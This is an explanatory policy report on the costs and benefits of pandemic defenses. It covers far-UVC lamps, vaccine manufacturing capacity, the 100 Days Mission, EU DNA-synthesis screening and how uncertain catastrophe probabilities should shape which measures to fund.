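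More light should not protect people less, so the homes probably differed in other ways. Because each type of installation was in only one home, nobody can separate the effect of the lamps from that of the building. The home with the large effect cleaned its common rooms daily, while the other cleaned them weekly. The trial also counted urinary infections, which often come from a patient's own bacteria and have little to do with the air. UV Medico, which made the lamps, is among the authors' affiliations. Kristensen and colleagues treat the results as preliminary and call for a randomized trial.

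They knew of only one randomized trial of far-UVC in care homes, and it was still under way when they published in June 2026. It is probably the Canadian trial that Nix, Meeker and colleagues describe in *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*. In three Nova Scotia homes, researchers randomly assign groups of 18 to 36 residents to common areas with either far-UVC lamps or identical-looking lamps that emit no far-UVC, according to Veeva's *Far UVC light devices in long term care facilities to reduce infections*. This design avoids the main flaw of the Danish trial because both types of lamp hang in the same home. A null result would not settle whether the lamps work in offices or against a more contagious virus.

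A government can buy masks without waiting for that trial. At $10 each, masks for every American would cost less than 3 percent of the lowest estimate for upgrading the country's buildings. The government has more reason to wait before ordering lamps nationwide, because a few more trials would cost very little compared with $120 billion.

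## What is vaccine manufacturing capacity worth before a pandemic?

Masks and cleaner air can slow a pandemic, but people can't rely on them forever. Vaccines could end that reliance if factories can make enough doses. After scientists detected COVID-19, it took about two years to produce enough vaccine for 70 percent of the world. Most of that time was spent scaling up production rather than discovering vaccines or getting them approved, according to *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023).

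Governments could shorten the wait for vaccines in the next pandemic by paying for factories now. Much of that capacity would go unused in an ordinary year, but delay in a pandemic is extremely expensive. Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* that each month of COVID-19 killed hundreds of thousands of people and cut world GDP by hundreds of billions of dollars.

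### A $60 billion program

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan estimated what the world would gain by building vaccine manufacturing capacity before a pandemic. They assumed that epidemics will be as frequent as in the past 20 years, with the same mix of small and large ones as since 1600. This gives about a 1 percent chance per year of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19. They did not account for AI or deliberate attacks.

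One estimate puts the expected loss from pandemics at $712 billion a year, nearly three-quarters of it from deaths. The rest comes from lost economic output and the future earnings that students lose when schools close. The calculation uses a value of $1.3 million per death, an estimate of the average value of a statistical life (VSL) worldwide.

That figure leaves out any pandemic deadlier than the highest estimate for the 1918 flu, equivalent to about 140 million deaths a year in today's population. The economists set this limit out of caution, since nobody knows how far the historical pattern extends. Without the limit, the expected loss more than doubles to about $1.5 trillion a year.

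The program would add capacity for 24 billion courses of vaccine a year (a course is two doses, enough for one person). Vaccinating 70 percent of the world in six months requires a rate of only about 11 billion courses a year. The program needs more because manufacturers have to commit to a vaccine before anyone knows whether it works. In the model, only 30 percent of capacity is ready to make a successful vaccine immediately. Another 40 percent can switch to one, which takes two months for mRNA vaccines and six months for other types. The remaining 30 percent can't be used in that pandemic.

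A third of the new capacity would be for mRNA vaccines and would cost $12 billion, at $1.50 for each course it can produce per year. The rest would cost $48 billion, at $3 per course. The initial total would be $60 billion, and replacing 8 percent of the capacity each year would cost about $5 billion annually.

Glennerster and colleagues compare this program with a world that builds capacity as fast as it can once a pandemic begins. They count only the next pandemic at least half as severe as COVID-19. Their distribution implies that such a pandemic has about a 1.5 percent chance of starting each year and would do about $22 trillion of harm on average at 2021 incomes. It may not come for decades, so discounting at 4 percent a year reduces the expected harm to $8.4 trillion.

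| Present value, in billions of dollars | Build during the pandemic | Build in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from the next serious pandemic | 8,400 | 8,400 |
| Harm that vaccination avoids | 246 | 785 |
| Cost of capacity and vaccines, minus rent | 15 | 50 |
| Net benefit | 231 | 735 |

Building in advance completes the vaccination campaign about seven months sooner, which avoids another $539 billion of harm. Subtracting $35 billion of extra cost leaves a gain of $504 billion, and the benefit-cost ratio is about 15. (One passage in the article gives the extra cost as $27 billion, which doesn't match the total.)

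In the formula used for other measures, R is only 6.4 percent ($539 billion out of $8.4 trillion). The economists assume that vaccines can prevent at most half of the harm and that there is a 1 in 5 chance no vaccine works. The program is still worthwhile because the loss is so large. If the pandemic began today, finishing seven months sooner would be worth about $1.4 trillion, or $200 billion a month, and the value of one month would cover 40 years of maintenance.

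### How much depends on renting out the factories

The $35 billion is low because Glennerster and colleagues assume that drug companies will rent the capacity between pandemics, which recovers 70 percent of the cost of building and maintaining it. This seems optimistic. At the peak of COVID-19 production, the world made 580 million doses of mRNA vaccine a month, or about 3.5 billion courses a year. The program would add 8 billion courses of mRNA capacity alone. Glennerster and colleagues also report that owners were shutting down some mRNA capacity as demand for COVID-19 vaccines fell, so few companies may want to rent more.

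Without the rent, the cost is $138 billion, which is the initial $60 billion plus about $87 billion of discounted maintenance, minus $9 billion saved during the pandemic. The gain falls from $504 billion to about $400 billion, and the benefit-cost ratio falls from 15 to about 4.

Without rent, the program breaks even if the yearly chance of a serious pandemic is about 0.3 percent, a fifth of the model's figure. With rent, the economists found that the program stays worthwhile until the chance is 20 times lower than they assumed. Some other assumptions change the gain by more than the rent does. With rent included, the gain is $328 billion at a discount rate of 6 percent and $1,045 billion at 2 percent. If vaccines can prevent at most 30 percent of the harm instead of half, the gain falls to $288 billion.

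A government also needs to know how much to build:

| Yearly capacity added | Initial cost | Net gain | Additional gain per additional dollar of initial cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion courses | $30 billion | $303 billion | $10 |
| 24 billion courses | $60 billion | $504 billion | $6.70 |
| 45 billion courses | $113 billion | $705 billion | $3.80 |

The first factories are the most valuable, but even the last ones in the table are worth building. Glennerster and colleagues chose the middle option partly because a bigger program might push up the price of equipment and skilled labor, an effect their model leaves out.

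A country would benefit from building vaccine factories even if others didn't. The economists estimate that the United States would gain $61 billion, or $183 per person, from a program of its own, and Brazil $15 billion. The factories become slightly less valuable as more countries build them, unlike DNA screening laws, which become more valuable as more countries adopt them. A country that already has factories competes less for scarce supplies in the pandemic, which helps countries that don't. Each government is therefore tempted to let others build first.

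### Why companies don't build it themselves

Drug companies may not build extra capacity without help, even if it is very valuable. Their return depends on selling vaccines in a pandemic that may be decades away, at prices that governments and the public will want to keep low.

Economists who advised governments during COVID-19 estimated that vaccine capacity was worth far more than companies charged for the vaccines. Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), a blog post by Alex Tabarrok, one of Castillo's co-authors, values the 3 billion courses of yearly capacity available in 2021 at $17.4 trillion, or $5,800 per course. Companies sold the vaccines for between $6 and $40. Two other co-authors, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Bigger Is Better When It Comes to Vaccine Production* (2021), said that factories running at that rate could supply rich countries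 within the year and everyone else a year later.

The $5,800 is an average, and each course from another factory would have been worth less. Tabarrok estimates that going from 2 billion to 3 billion courses was worth $2.4 trillion, or $2,400 per course, which is still 60 times the highest price. That estimate implies that the first 2 billion courses were worth an average of about $7,500 each.

Higher prices alone wouldn't close the gap. A company that receives the same price for a dose in January or in December has little reason to pay for faster production. It also risks building capacity for a vaccine that fails, as 70 percent of vaccine programs did in clinical trials over two decades. Companies normally wait for trial results before they build. In a pandemic, society gains if they build during the trials, even though much of the investment will be wasted.

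Glennerster and colleagues want governments to pay for capacity instead of ordering doses in advance, because a company with an order for doses can fill it slowly, which makes other customers wait longer. However, a reserved factory may not work when it's needed. During COVID-19, contamination prevented the American manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions from fulfilling its reserve contracts. The economists would encourage owners to make other vaccines in the reserved factories between pandemics, which would show that the factories still work.

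### Vaccines within 100 days

Having the first vaccine ready sooner also saves time. The 100 Days Mission, which Britain launched in 2021 and the G7 and G20 endorsed, aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale manufacturing within 100 days of recognizing a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. For COVID-19, this took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genome.

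Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated what meeting the target would have achieved. They fitted a model of the pandemic to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, excluding China. Then they moved the start of vaccination forward by 232 days, to April 20, 2020, and kept each country's campaign otherwise unchanged.

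| Scenario | Deaths avoided by the end of 2021 |
|---|---|
| Vaccination starts after 100 days | 8.3 million |
| The same, but governments lift restrictions earlier | 5.8 million |
| Vaccination starts after 100 days, with more manufacturing and stronger health systems | 11 million |

The 8.3 million lives are worth $14.35 trillion when each year of life is given a monetary value. Imperial College London's *Imperial modelling shows 100 Days Mission could have saved 8 million lives* also reports savings of $1.4 trillion in lost productivity and $63 billion in hospital costs. The first figure is about ten times the productivity figure mostly because it counts the value of years of life, so a finance ministry that looks only at economic output will see a much smaller benefit than a health economist.

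In the first scenario, 4.8 million of the lives saved, more than half, would have been in lower-middle-income countries, where vaccination often started too late to prevent deaths from the Delta variant.

Starting vaccination 232 days earlier saves about seven and a half months, close to the seven months gained by building factories in advance. But the 100-day target brings the first dose forward, while more factories shorten the wait between the first dose and the billionth. The study's first scenario implicitly depends on both, because the earlier campaigns could proceed at their real pace only if manufacturers also scaled up 232 days sooner.

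Barnsley and colleagues didn't estimate the cost of meeting the target, so their study doesn't give a benefit-cost ratio. One of their funders was the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organization that pays for vaccine development and leads much of the work on the target. CEPI says it needs $3.6 billion for its next strategy and has secured $1.1 billion.

A rough calculation suggests that the missing $2.5 billion would break even if it raised the chance of meeting the target by only 0.2 percentage points. At a 1 percent chance per year, a pandemic like COVID-19 has nearly a 10 percent chance of starting within a decade, so the expected benefit of being able to meet the target is about $1.4 trillion before discounting. But this assumes that a vaccine as good as those for COVID-19 is possible, and the money would do little if regulators, trial sites or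 factories weren't ready.

In *Realising the 100 Days Mission*, a report that CEPI commissioned from RAND and Brown University, Rodriguez-Rincon, Ward and colleagues (2026) call the mission's target "not yet achievable". In June 2026, defense and health leaders at an exercise in Kuala Lumpur worked through a fictional outbreak and ranked what they would most want in place beforehand. Their top priority was permanent funding for vaccine development, trials and manufacturing, including production before a vaccine is approved. Their ranking supports the case for paying in advance, though they chose from a prepared list and didn't estimate returns.

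The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which supports the mission, warns in its latest report, IPPS (2026), that the political and economic foundations of preparedness have weakened while the science has advanced. The secretariat will finish its work at the end of 2026.

### If the pandemic is an attack

CEPI's chair, Jane Halton, writes in the introduction to the RAND and Brown report that natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks will all require the same response systems. They will all require the same laboratories, trial sites and factories, but these systems may not work equally well against each kind of outbreak.

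An attacker may choose or design a pathogen that existing vaccines can't stop and for which new ones are hard to develop. Glennerster and colleagues' model assumes that vaccines can prevent 50 percent of the harm from a pandemic, but the program remains worthwhile as long as they can prevent about 3 percent, or about 13 percent without rental income. Vaccines might well prevent less than 3 percent of the harm from a pathogen designed to defeat them.

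The $504 billion comes entirely from natural epidemics, so this affects only how much an analyst can add for attacks. Suppose AI and other technology add half a percentage point to the 1.5 percent yearly chance of a serious pandemic. The gain from the factories rises to about $600 billion if vaccines work as well against attacks as against natural diseases, but stays at $504 billion if they don't work against attacks at all. In that case, the added risk needs some other defense.

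Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues note that a drug treatment may reach patients before a vaccine is ready, and participants in the exercise wanted armies and health agencies to develop treatments together. Drugs are also easier to manufacture at scale, according to Glennerster and colleagues, so idle drug factories are less valuable than idle vaccine factories.

An attacker could also release several pathogens at once. Factories that can make enough vaccine for 70 percent of the world in six months would need about 18 months to make enough for three diseases, and each vaccine would need its own trials. The same capacity would protect people less well, but an additional factory might be worth more than in the model because every existing one would be overloaded.

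Speed is the hardest problem. Suppose 1,000 people are infected when scientists recognize a new virus, and infections double every five days. After 100 days, infections would have doubled 20 times, to about a billion. A vaccine that met the 100-day target would come too late for most of the world. If masks, cleaner air and distancing lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, only 32,000 people would have been infected by then. A fast vaccine is therefore worth much more to a country that can slow the virus until the vaccine arrives.

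Vaccine factories also need electricity, deliveries and healthy staff. The economists' model has no term for a collapse of essential services, so factories in it keep running however deadly the disease is. In the worst attacks, real factories might close before making many doses. A respirator stockpile for essential workers could prevent this if it included vaccine workers, and the stockpile and the factories would then be worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

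### Can AI speed up the defense?

Vaccine optimists reply that defenders have new technology too. Platform vaccines use the same basic design for many diseases, so developers change only the part that determines what the immune system attacks. Glennerster and colleagues write that switching an mRNA production line to another disease may be "a simple programming exercise", though they caution that mRNA may not work for every virus.

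CEPI wants to take this further by developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses. Developers could then adapt a prototype to a new member of the family instead of starting again. About 40 viral families are known to infect humans, and Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues say the approach will take considerable time to put into practice. An engineered virus would probably resemble a virus in one of these families, but someone trying to evade vaccines could design it to resemble them as little as possible.

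CEPI also plans to use AI in research and development. Evidence from 2026, such as Anthropic's report of AI-designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, suggests that AI can design useful molecules, but design is only an early step in developing a vaccine. A candidate must still pass safety tests and clinical trials, and then manufacturers must make billions of doses. Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues found that the main barriers to the 100-day target are often operational rather than technical. If so, faster design tools will save less time than their speed suggests unless funding, trials and factories improve too.

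The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the July update to its Apollo Program for Biodefense, focuses on those early steps. The commission recommends investing in AI that discovers medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests) and using AI to summarize research, choose the most promising approaches to test, and plan the response to an outbreak. To support this work, it wants secure access to the best AI systems, well-organized biological data and trained staff in place before a crisis.

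The update contains no budget or cost-benefit estimate, and it doesn't discuss manufacturing capacity. The economists' figures allow a rough estimate of what the proposals might be worth. If saving a month in a serious pandemic is worth $200 billion, and such a pandemic has a 1.5 percent chance of starting each year, then the ability to save that month is worth about $3 billion a year to the world. A program of AI-assisted countermeasure research that cost $1 billion a year would need to save about ten days to break even. But those ten days would be worth that much only if factories were free to start production ten days sooner.

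## How do priorities change when the probability changes?

Most of the estimates so far depend on the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and forecasts of that chance differ 200-fold. A government can still work out which forecasts would change its decision, even if it can't tell which is right.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a measure costs C a year and removes a share R of the risk of a catastrophe that would do harm worth H. If the yearly chance of the catastrophe is p, the expected benefit is p × H × R. The measure breaks even when this equals C. Dividing both sides by H × R gives the break-even probability:

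p* = C / (H × R)

The measure is worth its cost if the true chance is higher than p*. Everyday benefits, such as fewer colds, offset part of the cost. If they are worth B a year, the formula becomes p* = (C − B) / (H × R).

Someone using p* only needs to judge whether the true chance is higher or lower than p*, not forecast it exactly. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's threshold of 0.0001 a year for extinction had the same purpose. But p* still depends on R, which researchers can't measure directly either. If a measure might remove from 2 to 20 percent of the risk, the highest plausible p* is ten times the lowest.

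### Two measures that change places

In this invented comparison, a government has $1 billion a year to spend on one of two measures against a catastrophe that would cause $10 trillion of harm. Measure A removes 20 percent of the risk and has no other benefit. Measure B removes only 5 percent but also saves $3 billion a year by preventing ordinary illness.

Measure A breaks even at an annual probability of 0.05 percent ($1 billion / ($10 trillion × 0.2)). Measure B is worth buying at any probability, because its everyday savings exceed its cost.

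| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Benefit of A | Net benefit of A | Benefit of B | Net benefit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.2 billion | −$0.8 billion | $3.05 billion | $2.05 billion |
| 0.2% | $4 billion | $3 billion | $4 billion | $3 billion |
| 1.5% | $30 billion | $29 billion | $10.5 billion | $9.5 billion |

Each additional 0.1 percentage points of risk adds $2 billion to A's benefit and only $0.5 billion to B's, which narrows the gap between them by $1.5 billion. B is $3 billion ahead at zero risk, so the two are equal at 0.2 percent, and A is the better buy above that.

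The 0.2 percent figure is Parry and colleagues' latest median forecast, and the 1.5 percent figure is Williams and colleagues' median forecast for AI that matches top virologists. Both forecasts include epidemics that would do far less than $10 trillion of harm, so the case for A would be weaker than the table suggests. Even so, whether A is much better than B or no better at all could depend on which survey the government believes.

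The ranking matters only because the government can't afford both. If B were already in place, A would act on the remaining 95 percent of the risk, so its break-even probability would rise slightly, to 0.053 percent. A government with $2 billion should buy both at any probability above that.

### How low could the risk be before DNA screening fails?

RAND calculated break-even values for a mandatory screening law in the EU. It changed one input at a time to find the value at which the law's expected net benefit in 2036 fell to zero.

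| Input | The law fails if the input is |
|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a large human-caused pandemic (RAND assumes 1% in 2027) | Below 0.06% |
| Harm to the EU from such a pandemic (RAND assumes €12 trillion to €28 trillion) | Below €1 trillion |
| Compliance with the law | Below 20% |
| Research that stops or leaves the EU (RAND assumes 0.6%) | Above 11% |

These thresholds make a net loss from the law look very unlikely, but several inputs could be worse than expected at once. RAND's simulations vary all the inputs together, and 7 percent of them show a net loss, mostly those that draw a low chance of a pandemic.

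RAND's break-even probability of 0.06 percent also looks too low. RAND estimates that in 2036 the law would bring €5.5 billion in benefits and €980 million in costs, and its sensitivity results show that benefits are almost proportional to the chance of a pandemic. Benefits should therefore equal costs at a probability of roughly 0.15 to 0.18 percent, nearly three times RAND's figure. By the same reasoning, the break-even level of harm should be about €3 trillion. Including the benefits RAND estimates if foreign sellers follow the EU's example would lower the break-even probability only to around 0.1 percent. At a forecast of 0.2 percent, the law's benefits still exceed its costs, but the forecast is only slightly above the recalculated break-even range, whereas it is well above RAND's figure.

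### Which inputs matter most

RAND also measured how much the law's benefits and costs in 2036 change when an input changes by 1 percent. The table shows the results, with a dash where the input is not among the ten with the largest effect.

| Input | Change in benefits | Change in costs |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the law | 1.41% | 0.91% |
| Size of the EU market for synthetic DNA and RNA | 1.00% | 1.03% |
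| EU GDP | 0.96% | – |
| Yearly chance of a large pandemic | 0.96% | – |
| Harm done by COVID-19 | 0.96% | – |
| Time to check a customer after a serious warning | – | 0.89% |
| Share of attackers who can import | 0.54% | – |

These figures don't show how uncertain each input is. Changing EU GDP or the chance of a pandemic by the same percentage has the same effect, but economists know GDP to within a few percent, while the estimated chance of a pandemic could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Market size hardly affects whether the law is worthwhile, because a bigger market raises costs and benefits about equally.

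Compliance has the largest effect on benefits, and it matters most to the officials who enforce the law because they can influence it through inspections and penalties. Officials can do little to reduce their uncertainty about the chance and harm of a pandemic, so these two inputs matter most to a legislator deciding whether to pass the law.

Attackers' behavior has more effect on the benefit of weaker policies. If 1 percent more attackers look for an EU seller that doesn't screen, the benefit of voluntary guidance changes by nearly 3 percent, and the benefit of a rule tied to EU grants changes by 1.3 percent. This input isn't among the ten most influential for the mandatory law, because attackers would find few such sellers. Evidence about how attackers shop for DNA is therefore most useful to a government that expects to leave part of the market unscreened.

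### When the probability makes no difference

If two measures act only on the same risk, a higher probability multiplies both benefits by the same number. Without its savings on ordinary illness, measure B would provide a quarter of A's benefit for the same price, whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.01 percent or 10 percent. A funder choosing between two such measures can compare how much risk each removes per dollar without settling the probability.

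This rule applies to benefits per dollar but not always to net benefits. The table scales RAND's average results for its three screening policies to other probabilities, assuming that benefits are proportional to the chance of a pandemic and that costs stay the same.

| Yearly chance of a large pandemic | Net benefit of the law (€ million a year) | Net benefit of the grant rule | Net benefit of voluntary guidance |
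|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −620 | −130 | −36 |
| 0.3% | 570 | 140 | 16 |
| 1% | 3,440 | 780 | 140 |

In all three rows, the grant rule returns slightly more per euro than the law, and voluntary guidance returns the least. But the ranking by net benefit changes. When the risk is very low, the law loses the most money because it costs the most.

The three policies are alternatives, so a government should choose the one with the largest net benefit. A funder who can buy many small measures with a fixed budget should instead rank them by benefit per dollar. The choice of criterion hardly matters here, because the law's net benefit overtakes the grant rule's at a probability of about 0.16 percent, almost exactly where both begin to pay for themselves.

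### When the kind of risk changes

A single overall probability may not show a change in who the attackers are. Suppose, using partly invented numbers, that lone attackers have a 0.15 percent chance of causing an epidemic each year and states have a 0.3 percent chance, and that both would do the same harm. A safeguard on AI models that stops a fifth of lone attackers lowers the total risk by 0.03 percentage points. A deterrence program with the same price that stops a fifth of state attacks lowers it by 0.06 points, so the program is more cost-effective.

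In Righetti's central estimates, AI that can coach people through laboratory work and attack planning raises the lone-attacker risk sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.05 percent. The safeguard would then remove 0.21 percentage points, three and a half times as much as the deterrence program. If AI mainly helped states instead, the deterrence program's existing advantage over the safeguard would grow, so a forecast of the total risk would not be enough to choose between them.

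The order of priorities can also change if whatever raises the probability makes some defenses weaker. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, the yearly risk is 0.1 percent and a vaccine program removes 20 percent of it. In the other, AI helps attackers design viruses that evade vaccines, so the risk is 1.9 percent and the program removes only 2 percent of it. Multiplying the average risk (1 percent) by the average share removed (11 percent) suggests that the program removes 0.11 percentage points. The correct average is 0.029 points, about a quarter as much, because the program works worst when the risk is highest. Masks would lose less of their value in the second future, so they could rank above vaccines even if the average share of risk they removed was smaller.

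A very high risk can even reduce everyday benefits, because people who die in a catastrophe don't live to enjoy them. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) models the value of scientific research in a world where engineered pandemics are possible. If these pandemics kill an additional 0.13 percent of people each year, or roughly 10 million, the return on research falls by about a quarter. Most forecasters expect much lower risks, at which the effect is negligible.

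### Whose forecast should count?

The natural way to handle conflicting forecasts is to average them, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. This gives the correct expected loss, but high forecasts have a lot of influence on the result.

Suppose an official choosing between measures A and B thinks the chance of a catastrophe is either 0.01 or 1.5 percent. If it is 0.01 percent, buying A is worse than buying B by $2.85 billion a year. If it is 1.5 percent, buying B is worse than buying A by $19.5 billion. Because the second mistake costs so much more, the official should buy A even if the higher forecast has only a 13 percent chance of being right.

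RAND's model shows the same pattern. It draws the chance of a pandemic from a skewed distribution with an average of 1 percent and a standard deviation of 1.5 percent. Half the values are below about 0.55 percent, and 70 percent are below the average. The highest tenth of the values contribute about 40 percent of the average.

An average can therefore depend on one forecaster. If ten forecasters say 0.02 percent and an eleventh says 5 percent, the median is 0.02 percent but the average is 0.47 percent, enough to make A the better buy. The eleventh forecaster may know something the others don't or may be wrong. Ignoring such high forecasts would be a mistake if one of them is right, but a funder who accepts them all will end up setting priorities by the highest one.

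Clancy's main question shows when a disagreement matters. He asks whether speeding up science is a good idea if it also brings forward the date when people can engineer deadlier viruses. AI is one of his reasons to expect that date to come soon, but he doesn't estimate its share of the risk. He takes his forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters and specialists disagreed more the worse the event was:

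| Forecast for engineered pandemics | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one kills more than 1% of people by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Additional deaths per year once the danger begins, as a share of the population | 0.0021% | 0.0385% | 18 |
| Yearly chance of extinction once the danger begins | 0.00016% | 0.02286% | about 140 |

Clancy derived the last two rows from the tournament's forecasts. If extinction is left out, the eighteenfold disagreement doesn't affect his conclusion, because faster science is worthwhile unless it raises annual deaths by about 0.13 to 0.15 percent of the population, and both groups' figures are well below that.

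The possibility of extinction changes whether faster science is worth the risk, because extinction would also eliminate the value of the long-term future. Under the specialists' forecast, faster science isn't worth the risk if that future is worth more than about 95 to 470 years of humanity's present welfare, depending on how Clancy models health. Under the superforecasters' forecast, the threshold is 19,000 to 91,000 years. Someone who values the future at 1,000 years of present welfare would therefore speed up science under the superforecasters' forecast but slow it down under the specialists'.

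### Why the best estimate in a list is usually too high

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when many options are compared, the one with the highest estimated value will, on average, turn out worse than its estimate, even if nobody is biased. This happens because every estimate contains some error, and an option is more likely to come first if its error is in its favor.

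Suppose ten biosecurity measures each truly return $2 per dollar, but the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The highest estimate will usually be about $10 per dollar, but a funder who chooses that measure will get $2, the same as from any of the others.

In simulations reported in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), the bias, measured as expected disappointment, shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because an option that is much better than the rest can rank first without its value being overestimated.

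Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate toward what is typical for measures of its kind, and adjusting uncertain estimates more. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician, describes a similar paper from 2007 that also used this approach, known as hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In the simplest version, the weight on the estimate is

1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

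and the rest of the weight goes to the typical value. For benefit-cost ratios, which can differ by factors of ten, it makes sense to apply the formula to their logarithms.

Suppose the typical measure returns $2 per dollar and true returns usually vary by a factor of three. One measure has an estimated return of $20, but the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so it gets a weight of 0.19 and the adjusted return is about $3. Another has an estimated return of $8, with a likely error of only a factor of 1.5. That estimate gets a weight of 0.88 and the adjusted return is nearly $7, which makes the second measure the better buy.

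The adjustment is hard to apply to catastrophes because nobody learns how much risk a measure removed, so an analyst has to guess both the typical value and the size of the errors. Still, the adjustment is a reason to distrust the highest ratios when the evidence behind them is weak. Matysik and colleagues' figures for far-UVC lamps, which go up to 290 for an ordinary winter, need a much larger adjustment than an estimate based on randomized trials would.

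If a funder compares masks with vaccines using the same probability of catastrophe for both, an error in that probability scales both estimates by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. The error does matter when the funder compares biosecurity with another cause, such as malaria. Someone who searches many possible disasters for the one with the highest expected loss will tend to find one whose probability has been overestimated.

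### When to study the risk first

Research on the probability is worth paying for only if the result could change a decision. Suppose the official choosing between A and B thinks the 1.5 percent forecast has a 25 percent chance of being right and the 0.01 percent forecast has a 75 percent chance. The weighted average is 0.38 percent, so the official would buy A. If the official learned that the lower forecast was right, they would switch to B, for a gain of $2.85 billion a year. There is a 75 percent chance of that, so knowing the true probability would be worth about $2.1 billion a year.

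No study is guaranteed to settle the question, but a $100 million study with a 10 percent chance of settling it would be worth about $210 million in the first year alone. Another protective measure would have to return more than $2 per dollar to be a better use of the money. If the official were instead choosing between forecasts of 0.5 and 1.5 percent, the study would be worth nothing for this decision, because A is the better buy under both forecasts.

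Waiting for research can cost more than the research is worth. RAND expects the screening law to bring a net benefit of €2.5 billion in 2027. If the law loses an average of €500 million a year in the 7 percent of simulations where it fails, knowing about those cases in advance would save about €35 million a year, or €350 million over a decade. Postponing the law for one year would forgo the expected €2.5 billion, about seven times the ten-year saving. This comparison depends on RAND's assumption of a 1 percent chance. Someone who thinks the chance is closer to the break-even point loses less by waiting and gains more from the research. The EU could also pass the law, study the risk while it is in force, and repeal it if the risk turned out to be very low.

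More discussion among forecasters may not help much. Participants in the tournament often spent dozens of hours on the forecasts, including debates between superforecasters and specialists, and still disagreed about the probability of extinction by a factor of 140. Experiments on parts of the problem can change people's minds, but not always enough to change a decision. The laboratory trial with novices lowered the median forecast to 0.2 percent, while a result showing a fivefold increase in success would have raised it to 0.7 percent. If a typical epidemic is as harmful as COVID-19, the screening law passes at both probabilities, though only narrowly at 0.2 percent.

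If the average epidemic would kill 3.4 million people instead of COVID-19's 7 million, the law's break-even probability would be roughly 0.35 percent. The law would then be worth its cost at a probability of 0.7 percent but not at 0.2 percent, so a new trial with better AI models could determine whether the law is justified.

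## Which measures pay for themselves without an estimate of AI risk?

A measure is "no-regret" if its benefits exceed its cost even without an AI-enabled catastrophe, for example because it prevents enough everyday illness or enough harm from natural pandemics. In the break-even formula, B is larger than C for such a measure, so the break-even probability is below zero and the measure is worth buying under any forecast of AI risk.

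B can include both regular benefits and rare ones. Cleaner air prevents some colds every winter, so a buyer soon sees a return. Protection against natural pandemics is worth a lot on average, but it may show no return for decades. Buyers may well regret the purchase in the meantime, even if it was a good one.

### How much harm do natural pandemics do?

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, collected records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, 182 of them with known death tolls. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and treatments cut many later epidemics short. They measured intensity as deaths per year as a share of the world's population. Among the larger epidemics, raising the minimum intensity tenfold leaves about a fifth as many. They combined this pattern with the number of epidemics from 2000 to 2019 and expected one as intense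 as COVID-19 every 59 years and one as intense as the 1918 flu every 400 years.

They corrected these figures in 2022. Bell, von Agris and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, report the corrected intervals as 129 years for an epidemic like COVID-19 and 877 years for one like the 1918 flu, or 292 years for the latter if new diseases start to emerge more often. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, used computer simulations and found a 2 to 3 percent chance each year of a pandemic with COVID-19's death toll, or one every 33 to 50 years.

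The expected number of deaths is harder to estimate than how often epidemics occur. If epidemics ten times as intense are a fifth as common, they contribute about twice as much to the total. Most of the expected deaths therefore come from the rarest epidemics, and the total keeps growing unless the analyst sets an upper limit. This is why Glennerster and colleagues' estimate doubled when they removed their limit.

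| Estimate | What it covers | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, Ando and colleagues (2022), in *The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics*, without the 1918 flu | New viruses from animals | 400,000 |
| Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk* | Influenza pandemics | 720,000 |
| Grilo | Epidemics since 1500 | 1.6 million |
| Madhav and colleagues | Respiratory pandemics | 2.5 million |
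| Bernstein and colleagues, with the 1918 flu | New viruses from animals | 3.3 million |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from how they treat the 1918 flu. Bernstein and colleagues assume it killed 50 million people, while Fan and colleagues use a minimum of 20 million. Bell and colleagues argue that a repeat would be less deadly, because most victims probably died of bacterial infections that antibiotics can now treat.

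Even so, the highest estimate is only about eight times the lowest, while forecasts of a human-caused epidemic differ by a factor of 200. An analyst who relies on natural pandemics still has to guess, but within a much narrower range.

Fan and colleagues estimate the expected loss from influenza pandemics at about $500 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of world income. About $80 billion of that is lost income, and the rest is the value of the lives lost. *A finance and health collaboration to counter pandemic threats* (Hutubessy, Agarwal and Aryaputri, 2024) cites a projection that COVID-19 would cost about $13.8 trillion in output through 2024. One such pandemic per century would cost an average of $138 billion a year, which is more than the $80 billion in lost income estimated for influenza.

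### Testing measures against natural pandemics alone

An analyst can test whether a measure pays for itself without counting AI risk by dividing its yearly cost by the expected yearly loss from natural pandemics. The result is the share of that loss the measure must prevent to break even.

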